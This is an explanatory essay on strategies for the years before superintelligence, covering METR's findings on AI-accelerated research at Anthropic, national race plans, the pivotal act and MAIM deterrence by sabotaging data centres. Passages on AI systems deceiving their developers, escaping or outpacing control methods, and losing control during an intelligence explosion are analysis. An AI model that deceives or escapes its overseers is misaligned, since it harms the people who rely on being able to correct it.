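# Strategies for the final period before superintelligence

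## What the final period is, and why anyone plans for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers, companies and governments expect the period between the two to be short, perhaps a few years, and they disagree sharply about what to do during it. Some want their own side to reach superintelligence first. Others want to stop short of superintelligence, slow development by treaty, or spend the time on safety research.

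The final period begins when AI can do much of AI research and ends when superintelligence arrives. Those who expect it to be short reason that AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems that can do much of it can help build better systems, which then do the research better still. This rapid, self-reinforcing growth in ability is called an intelligence explosion, or "recursive self-improvement" by AI companies and journalists. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes what might follow, with cheap machines able to replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and economic growth rates perhaps several orders of magnitude higher. The paper assumes this and does not try to prove it.

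Most of the arguments also rely on a few other terms. Compute is the specialised chips and processing that companies use to train and run AI. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. A project's lead is how long it could pause before its closest rival caught up, so a company six months ahead could spend six months on safety work before losing its lead. A large enough lead might become a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority that lets one actor dominate all others. Lock-in occurs when something such as a regime or a set of values becomes very hard to ever change.

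People who want to stop development favor a moratorium, an agreed and enforced halt beyond a stated limit. A moratorium needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. People who want to continue must decide when to make the handoff, the point at which they let AI systems continue safety research, and later make other decisions, without checking each step. Either approach could include benefit sharing, a commitment to give others part of the wealth, access or control that advanced AI brings.

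### How it might differ from the years before

In *AI endgame*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, borrows the term "endgame" from board games to describe this period. In a board game's endgame, he writes, players calculate the consequences of moves directly instead of relying on rules of thumb, and they may consider fewer moves. He thinks that before the end, AI companies are likely to see more clearly which companies lead, roughly by how much, whether being slightly ahead matters a great deal, and how dangerous the technology is. Coordination that benefited nobody earlier might then become worthwhile, and so might a pause. A company about to deploy a powerful model could show its rivals that it has one and ask them to be open in return, which it could not do before it had the model.

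Readers doubted that the clarity would come. New abilities may keep appearing unpredictably as models grow, or progress may depend on insights that nobody can foresee. Many chess games never reach an endgame. One reader thought war or elections were a better comparison, and was not sure that either becomes clearer towards the end. Stein-Perlman agreed that the clarity might never come and asked only that people plan for the possibility that it does.

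The claim that each choice matters more is easier to defend, since it follows from how fast events would move. Bostrom and colleagues note that governments typically need years or decades to work out international norms and institutions, and an intelligence explosion could happen faster than that. They conclude that the world needs the ability either to decide and act globally very fast or to slow events until ordinary decision-making can keep up. Much of the disagreement about the final period is over which of these abilities to build.

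### Why not leave the safety work until then

If researchers will know more in the final period, they have a reason to leave work until then. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that some work has to wait, because nobody can check an AGI's source code before it exists. But he rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

One argument is that the endgame should come sooner so that the important work can start. Byrnes answers that bringing it forward by some number of years is like having every safety researcher hibernate for that long, because they could have worked during those years and still done the endgame work afterwards.

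The other is that money and people should move from current research to later research, which will be better informed. He objects that there will be too little calendar time. Researchers in the endgame will be in a hurry, because someone less careful may deploy if they are not, and hiring a hundred times as many people does not make conceptual work go a hundred times faster. Supporting tools take time to build and test, and counterintuitive ideas take years to win agreement. Early hints about safety can also influence the choice of technical approach, which becomes very hard to change once one approach is nearly complete. Researchers may also find a fault without knowing how to fix it. For example, a team that catches its system deceiving people might unknowingly train it to deceive more skilfully.

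The best reply came from a reader who imagined AI systems doing most of the research. If three companies have such systems now and one cares mainly about safety, perhaps a third of the automated research goes to safety. In two years, if five less careful firms have caught up, the share might be an eighth. On those numbers, an earlier endgame could be safer. The reader said this assumes, among other things, that AI systems short of AGI can do useful alignment research and are safe enough to use. Several later proposals depend on the same assumptions.

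There is also a milder case for waiting. In *Which questions can't we punt*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant compares present planners to people before the industrial revolution, who could reasonably have expected humanity to get much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. This argument works if the better thinking arrives in time. But researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have commonly found across their projects that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*. Their colleague Rachel Steratore urged people to prepare now in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, broadcast on 24 November 2026.

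### Where things stand in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on whether the final period has begun concerns one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses AI risks, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks is now about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that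 METR was sure faster growth in compute did not cause the change. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with wide uncertainty.

The companies' own reports also indicate that AI is contributing more to AI research. According to Anthropic figures cited in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from end to end in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Employees using the strongest internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave that number very little weight because staff answered casually and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety documentation for two new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its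 statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The feedback is not yet self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems do not yet keep improving their successors without people supplying the key steps. METR found that Anthropic's research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw signs, however, that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

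Anthropic set a warning line at two years of progress in a single year, and said in August that it had not reached that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the line. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line.

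The philosopher Toby Ord questions the doubling because one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. After adjusting for that, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That is a fair answer to Ord, but the public cannot inspect the redacted evidence.

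Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive differ widely. After METR's report of November 2026, Shlegeris gave about a one in three chance that AI companies build it within a year. His fellow safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called the report a big update towards superintelligence in one to two years. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Bostrom and colleagues cite slower forecasts from surveys in 2016 and 2018, in which most machine-learning researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and superintelligence 75% likely within 30 years after that. Those researchers had seen nothing like today's systems. Slow forecasts have more recent defenders, but they mostly argue about how AI spreads.

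On Stein-Perlman's point about clarity, Anthropic did disclose some information. But it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, and researchers at both organisations are still unsure how to interpret what they saw. Rivals therefore know that Anthropic has sped up, but they don't know exactly why.

### What "maximising the benefits" can mean

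Everyone who plans for superintelligence wants it to do a great deal of good, but that leaves open who should benefit. Bostrom and colleagues ask whether the special circumstances of superintelligence should lead a person to give an aim more or less weight than they already do, which avoids having to choose one ethical theory. The aims that gain weight from many different starting views fall under four headings.

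| Heading | Policy aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence eventually and spread its products soon; develop affordable safety methods and use them with caution; be able to stabilise the world by drastic means if coordination would otherwise fail catastrophically; avoid chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the gains; meet widely acceptable wants that cost a tiny fraction of resources; keep enough continuity to limit the concentration and reshuffling of wealth and power |
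| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; coordinate the creation of new beings |
| Process | Govern with wisdom, thinking from first principles and technical understanding; decide fast, or slow events down; adapt laws and norms |

People now alive have a strong reason to want superintelligence soon, because it might make it possible to cure ageing, and those who die before it arrives would miss the cure. But someone who cares little about the distant part of a very long life might prefer superintelligence to arrive only when they are near death, because its arrival could be dangerous.

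Counting future beings changes how delay compares with extinction risk. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support something like 10³⁵ human lives, or 10⁵⁸ digital minds. With that many lives at stake, a small rise in the risk of extinction does enormous expected harm, while a few years' delay does almost none. Most of these beings would be digital, so their treatment matters too.

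All of present humanity stands between these. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, the authors argue, so fairness requires that she also share the benefit. They calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, the main danger would be an owner who gives nothing.

The authors deliberately left the good of a single nation out of the table. They list only aims that everyone could endorse at once, and not everyone could endorse giving each country a stronger reason to get ahead of the others. Governments still plan in national terms, however, and a proposal that serves one country well may do badly by the other three standards.

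### The view that no such period is coming

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption behind all this planning. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal. They think it may transform society, but as a tool that people adopt over time. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them, each of which moves at its own pace. They argue that institutions and regulation keep adoption decades behind what the technology can do in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic effect.

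If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are right in "AI as Normal Technology", there is no final period to plan for. In a passage quoted in the online legal journal Jotwell, they compare themselves to someone at the start of the industrial revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They expect people to be better able to prepare for superintelligence if it ever comes into view. Until then, they would rather reduce uncertainty and build general resilience, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal.

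In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she argues that gradual early effects do not show that a technology will continue like earlier ones. She accepts that some of the paper's policy advice may be correct, though for nearly the opposite reason. In her view, the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up, because AI is not normal.

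Narayanan and Kapoor describe obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, courts and banks. But an intelligence explosion needs adoption only inside a few AI companies, where the people who build the tools also use them and adoption has been quick. METR's findings strengthen this objection, though Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of benchmarks is still reasonable, because METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and messier research may not have sped up as much. The advice to prepare later, however, depends on a long interval between the first clear signs and the intelligence explosion. If Greenblatt's figure of one to two years is roughly right, that interval would be too short for the work Byrnes describes.

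## Winning first: one nation or alliance secures the lead

Some of the people who expect a final period before superintelligence want their own country, or an alliance of countries, to reach it first. That country or alliance would build up a lead by getting more and better chips than its rivals, attracting the best researchers and keeping out spies. Once it had superintelligence, it would use its advantage to set terms for the rest of the world, such as forbidding anyone else to build it.

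People in Silicon Valley spent years discussing a U.S. national project to build superintelligence before the idea became mainstream in 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could secure such a project. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

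### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did most to spread the idea with *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. One of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that whoever has superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He adds that nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and robot factories could build thousands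 of interceptors for each of its missiles.

He did not think the American lead was secure. By his estimate, Chinese chips gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's, but China could afford the extra expense, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. America's better algorithms might soon be worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times as many chips, but security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the algorithms.

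His answer, in *IV. The Project*, is for the government to take charge. The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. The government might deal with this venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site, under strict vetting and constant monitoring. Allies join under a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' atomic research and agreed not to use the weapon against others without each other's consent. Once the dangerous period is over, the companies go back to civilian products.

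The project can use some of its lead for safety, perhaps by stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its compute to alignment research. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it offers China and other adversaries a deal. If they accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence, they get the peaceful benefits of the technology and a promise that the United States will not interfere in their affairs. Aschenbrenner models this on the nuclear bargain, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power in return for promising not to build bombs.

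He presents much of this as a forecast. He thinks no American government would let a start-up control such a weapon once it understood what the start-up was building, so the state will step in whether or not anyone wants it to. He expected the project to be running by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. He would prefer the government to start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, because it needs that time to secure the labs and build a working organisation. If Greenblatt's forecast of superintelligence within one to two years is right, most of that time has gone.

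### Amodei's alliance of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to lead. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, first set out the plan, which he called an "entente strategy". Under this plan, the democracies would secure their supply chain, scale up AI quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to gain military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and take the same offer. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period just after the Soviet collapse, when democracies had the upper hand.

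Amodei worries much more about the winners in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He still ranks the Chinese government as the greatest danger, but he puts democracies that compete in AI second and includes AI companies further down the list. Repressive governments have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. AI tools need very few people to operate them, so a democratic government could also turn them on its own citizens. He would therefore let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

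The same essay gives a stronger reason for hurry, which is that the country in front may pull further ahead during an intelligence explosion. Amodei does not want an authoritarian country to start one first. He considers chips the greatest bottleneck and thinks China is several years behind in making the best ones in quantity. Since the critical period probably falls within those years, he opposes selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Aschenbrenner had been less hopeful about restricting chips because he thought China could make do with older ones, and he worried more about theft.

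Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a version of the coalition with entry requirements. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to outsiders, coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against AI-enabled attacks and reject AI-powered repression. Like-minded democracies would join first, followed by other states prepared to meet the standards, and every member would keep full authority over its own affairs. At home, Amodei wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He had earlier supported only transparency laws. Three months after making these proposals, he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

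Other countries could accept these terms more easily than those of 2024, because they ask a government to give up certain uses of AI rather than to support a campaign for democracy. The change matters less for a large state that stays outside the coalition. Amodei still wants the coalition to contain and outcompete repressive regimes, and he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The Chinese government would probably find the 2026 essay about as threatening as the 2024 one.

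### The pivotal act

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect the leader to bargain with everyone else. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a version without bargaining. He argued that the first project to build AGI must use it for a "pivotal act", one very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Aligning the project's own system would not be enough, because a less careful group would soon build its own AGI.

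His usual example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He said he did not advocate this and chose it only to show roughly how powerful the system would need to be. The central difficulty in his argument is that he knew of no way for an AI to stop every other project while it was still too weak to be dangerous. The project would therefore have to align a very powerful system soon after building it, with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

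Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to the idea earlier that year in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. One of his objections is that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a lab intends to shut down all the others by force, other labs and governments have good reason to distrust it and race against it. Its own staff also have to trust whoever would make the decision.

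He also thinks that even if the world needs to stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one lab has to do so alone. A lab with a powerful system could show governments what such systems can do, help them develop ways to monitor chips, and leave enforcement to institutions with the authority for it.

Critch's alternative is slower, so a lab that expected a careless rival to finish within weeks might not have time for it. But his point about trust applies from the day the lab forms its plan, which may be years before anyone knows whether time is short. Yudkowsky has since turned to governments, calling in a 2023 article for TIME for a moratorium that states would enforce, if necessary by bombing a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

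### What has to be true for the strategy to work

In each version, the leader needs a large enough lead, must be able to hide or defend it, must solve alignment before it runs out, and must then treat everyone else well. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race makes sense only if superintelligence gives the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage, and only if states are rational and know this. The paper assumes both conditions and examines what would follow.

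Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead could be enough but a two-month lead would leave no margin, because fear of China would push the United States through its own intelligence explosion without a pause. But a lead brings dominance only if AI improves very fast as it nears superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that if it improves gradually, other states will build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see the advantage coming and interfere. That speed would also give researchers little time to understand one system before a stronger one replaces it. A long lead would help if the leader were willing to use it up by slowing down.

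Keeping the lead is harder still. *America's Superintelligence Project* states that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Aschenbrenner favors much tighter security, but Katzke and Futerman doubt it can ever be good enough. They note that spies got key information out of the Manhattan Project. Extreme security may also put off talented researchers, and a project concentrated at a few sites is easier to attack.

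If the security works anyway, China cannot keep up by stealing the technology, and it sees a rival approaching a weapon that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent. This gives it a reason to go to war, and it might attack the data centres, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each:

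- The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then the rival isn't racing, and the main reason to race against it disappears.
- The leader conceals how close it is. But satellites can see huge data centres, and a rival can also track energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- The rival thinks that it will probably win. But then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

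The argument about war makes a strong case that rivals would have a motive to attack, but a motive does not make an attack likely. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project through spies and responded by copying the bomb, though it was an American ally at the time and could hardly have bombed New Mexico. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but this is weak evidence about what real governments would do. A rival might also stop at sabotage, and some strategists would base a whole policy on the threat of it.

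Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger, writing in a note to his essay that there will be a strong incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy pulls irreversibly ahead. The deal he would offer China is partly meant to prevent a last-minute attack. But he would offer it once it is clear that the United States will win, when China would have the most reason to strike. China would have to rely on a promise of non-interference from a country that would soon have little to lose by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman argue that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change what each stands to gain or lose.

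People disagree about alignment more than about any other part of the strategy. On his blog, For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner writes that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks researchers can solve alignment with a few months of well-funded work has good reason to want the most careful country in the lead. If alignment takes decades, no plausible lead is long enough, so it hardly matters who is ahead.

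Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind racing make a loss of control both more likely and more harmful, though they take no position on how likely it is. A system that can defeat a great power's armed forces can also defeat those of the country that built it. Progress rapid enough to give one country such a system may also outpace its methods of control, which may not work on a system many times more capable than the one they were designed for. Racing also draws money and people away from safety research.

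To keep the winner from abusing its power, Aschenbrenner wants the government in charge of the project, because its courts, laws and chain of command have survived for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He also admits that anyone with the winner's power would find it very hard not to use it to crush opposition.

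Katzke and Futerman think this problem could defeat the purpose of the race, which for its advocates is to protect liberal democracy. An advantage over every foreign army would also be an advantage over everyone at home. The few people who run the project would hold it, and they might use it to carry out a coup. They would have built the system in a hurry and in secret, without asking the public. An obedient AI would not remove the danger. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and a superintelligence would likewise need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions.

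Amodei's proposals of June 2026 are the most serious attempt by an advocate of the strategy to deal with this. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and he suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have access to an off switch. These rules could work if they take effect before the systems are deployed, but he admits that AI moves much faster than Congress. Others doubt his choice of winner. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs finds his view of the world shockingly simple, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. The writer also dislikes the word "entente", which was the name of one of the alliances that went to war in 1914.

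### Whether a rival would race anyway

People who favour racing can accept nearly all of this and still reply that the alternative is worse. If China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, holding back only affects who gets it. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would not hold, because any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that the winner could dominate everyone else. He contrasts it with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated could gain little by building a few more. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a secret crash programme could threaten everybody. He thinks superintelligence resembles this second case as long as a few months' lead would be decisive.

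Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a sensible government might reach this conclusion. Suppose the United States believes there is a 10% chance it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it builds, accepting a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. If an agreement with inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10%, the same government would hold back.

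They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one state, using their illustrative numbers.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state believes the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. With numbers like these, modest trust would be enough, and inspectors would not need to catch every violation.

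But the result depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, say 12, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement is about the value of racing alone, which the table sets at 2. Aschenbrenner expects a country with a long lead to have time for safety and to benefit from winning, which would make the value much higher. Katzke and Futerman keep it low because of the three dangers they describe. They may have set it too low, since a country racing alone would have less reason to rush, and rushing is part of why they fear a loss of control. The danger from concentrated power would remain, as would the risk that the other state found out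 and attacked.

Critics also object that the leading nation's actions can influence what its rival decides. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another state less safe. The second state responds in the same way, and both may end up in more danger although neither wanted a war. American secrecy, export controls and military AI could easily have this effect. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the United States tightening secrecy and preparing an AI-powered military while Beijing is already alert to what superintelligence would bring. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark argues that the strategy is against America's national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

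Aschenbrenner's wording gives the critics some support. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, so he did not think it was already making an all-out effort. A public American plan to gain military dominance would probably wake it up. He would answer that rapid progress and enormous company valuations would do so anyway. He is probably right, but how hard China tries may still depend on what it thinks the United States intends to do with a victory.

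The critics' case has its own weak point, the difficulty of telling a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman expected this to be fairly easy, because such a project would need the very largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy, but added that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make it harder. By late 2026 the distinction was already less clear. METR found that AI was speeding up research on the next models at Anthropic, which also sells its models to ordinary customers.

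Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can try to keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. It could protect its labs and limit chip exports while offering to hold back on superintelligence if China does the same and each side can verify that the other is complying. If the talks failed, it would still have some of the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work. But it would be hard to convince Beijing that the offer was sincere while American export controls were holding China back.

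## Deterrence by threatened sabotage, and defence as an alternative

A country that gets close to superintelligence gives its rivals a motive to attack its data centres. Katzke and Futerman see this as a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the same motive to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

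They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. Under MAIM, a state that seeks sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, so it has less reason to try.

### How the threat would work

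A rival that builds superintelligence might keep control of it and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other governments would fear both outcomes, whatever the rival promised. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not comfort Russia. They expect a threatened government to act before its rival completes the project.

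Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's possible responses to a rival's AI project as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which states already carry out against each other. The next is hidden sabotage that spoils a training run, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. Missile strikes on data centres are higher up, and threats against targets unconnected with AI are at the top. A government can start low and climb only if its rival carries on, so the rival has several chances to back down. The nearest precedent is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

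They expect a regime like this to emerge by itself, because AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

To make the regime safer, governments would tell one another which projects they regard as threatening and how they would respond. They would develop inspections to distinguish such projects from ordinary commercial services, and build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer civilians. They would also avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals become alarmed, in effect deliberately leaving their own AI industries open to attack.

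It is not always clear how much of this is prediction and how much is advice, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A defender of the paper replied under their article that it is both, because AI projects are vulnerable now and states should work to keep them that way. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks.

Two other policies go with deterrence. The first, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and the files containing the most capable models away from terrorists, whom threats between governments do not deter. Governments would track chips much as they track nuclear material. The second, competitiveness, would have a country make chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply, and use AI in its economy and armed forces so that it does not fall behind.

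MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence, perhaps by some years, but superintelligence is still the eventual goal. If AI makes countries richer and relations between them improve, they could begin an intelligence explosion together. They would proceed slowly under joint supervision, accept little risk, and negotiate how to share the benefits. This would serve far more people than a victory by one country, but it requires a great deal of trust between governments that have spent years preparing to sabotage each other's laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats could help bring it about, because wary rivals will accept a voluntary halt only if they can detect cheating and stop it.

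### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, both AI policy researchers, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and doubt that AI meets them.

| Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|
| A launch is an unmistakable line | Progress comes in small steps |
| The victim sees the missiles coming | Rivals may not see a project, or may misjudge it |
| The victim knows who attacked | An AI-run attack may leave no clear culprit |
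| Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| The counterstrike almost certainly succeeds | Owners can rebuild, or move training elsewhere |
| Weapons do nothing until people fire them | Advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja call such comparisons unhelpful. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it becomes dangerous, so a state does not need to survive a first strike or know who carried it out. That makes some rows of the comparison irrelevant. But the lower rungs of the escalation ladder serve as warnings, and they fail if the victim mistakes sabotage for a software fault.

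Rivals may struggle to tell how close a project is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what it is computing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that hardware is an unreliable guide to progress because new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost much less than its American competitors. A government that watched only chips could miss a breakthrough like that. It could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Better spying would help, but a spy who can follow a lab's progress can often steal its methods too, and the lab has good reason to plant false information.

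Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold in time. METR's staff had permission to work inside Anthropic and still could not determine how much progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage, but can only get them by threatening sabotage if the rival crosses that threshold.

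Hendrycks and Khoja draw a clear line at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no people involved, but companies approach that line gradually. Strategists call this "salami slicing", because no single step seems worth a fight. MIRI adds that a model trained to be better at programming in general will also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. Claude's share of Anthropic's research, for example, grew over several months, and it is hard to say in which month China should have objected.

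Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence does not need a precise threshold, but the example supports their case less well than it seems to, because everyone notices when a power grid fails. A lab can automate its research in secret, leaving rivals unsure what it has done, as well as where the threshold lies.

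MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than stop it. Developers who notice tampering with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly, though the analyst admits that a few games prove little.

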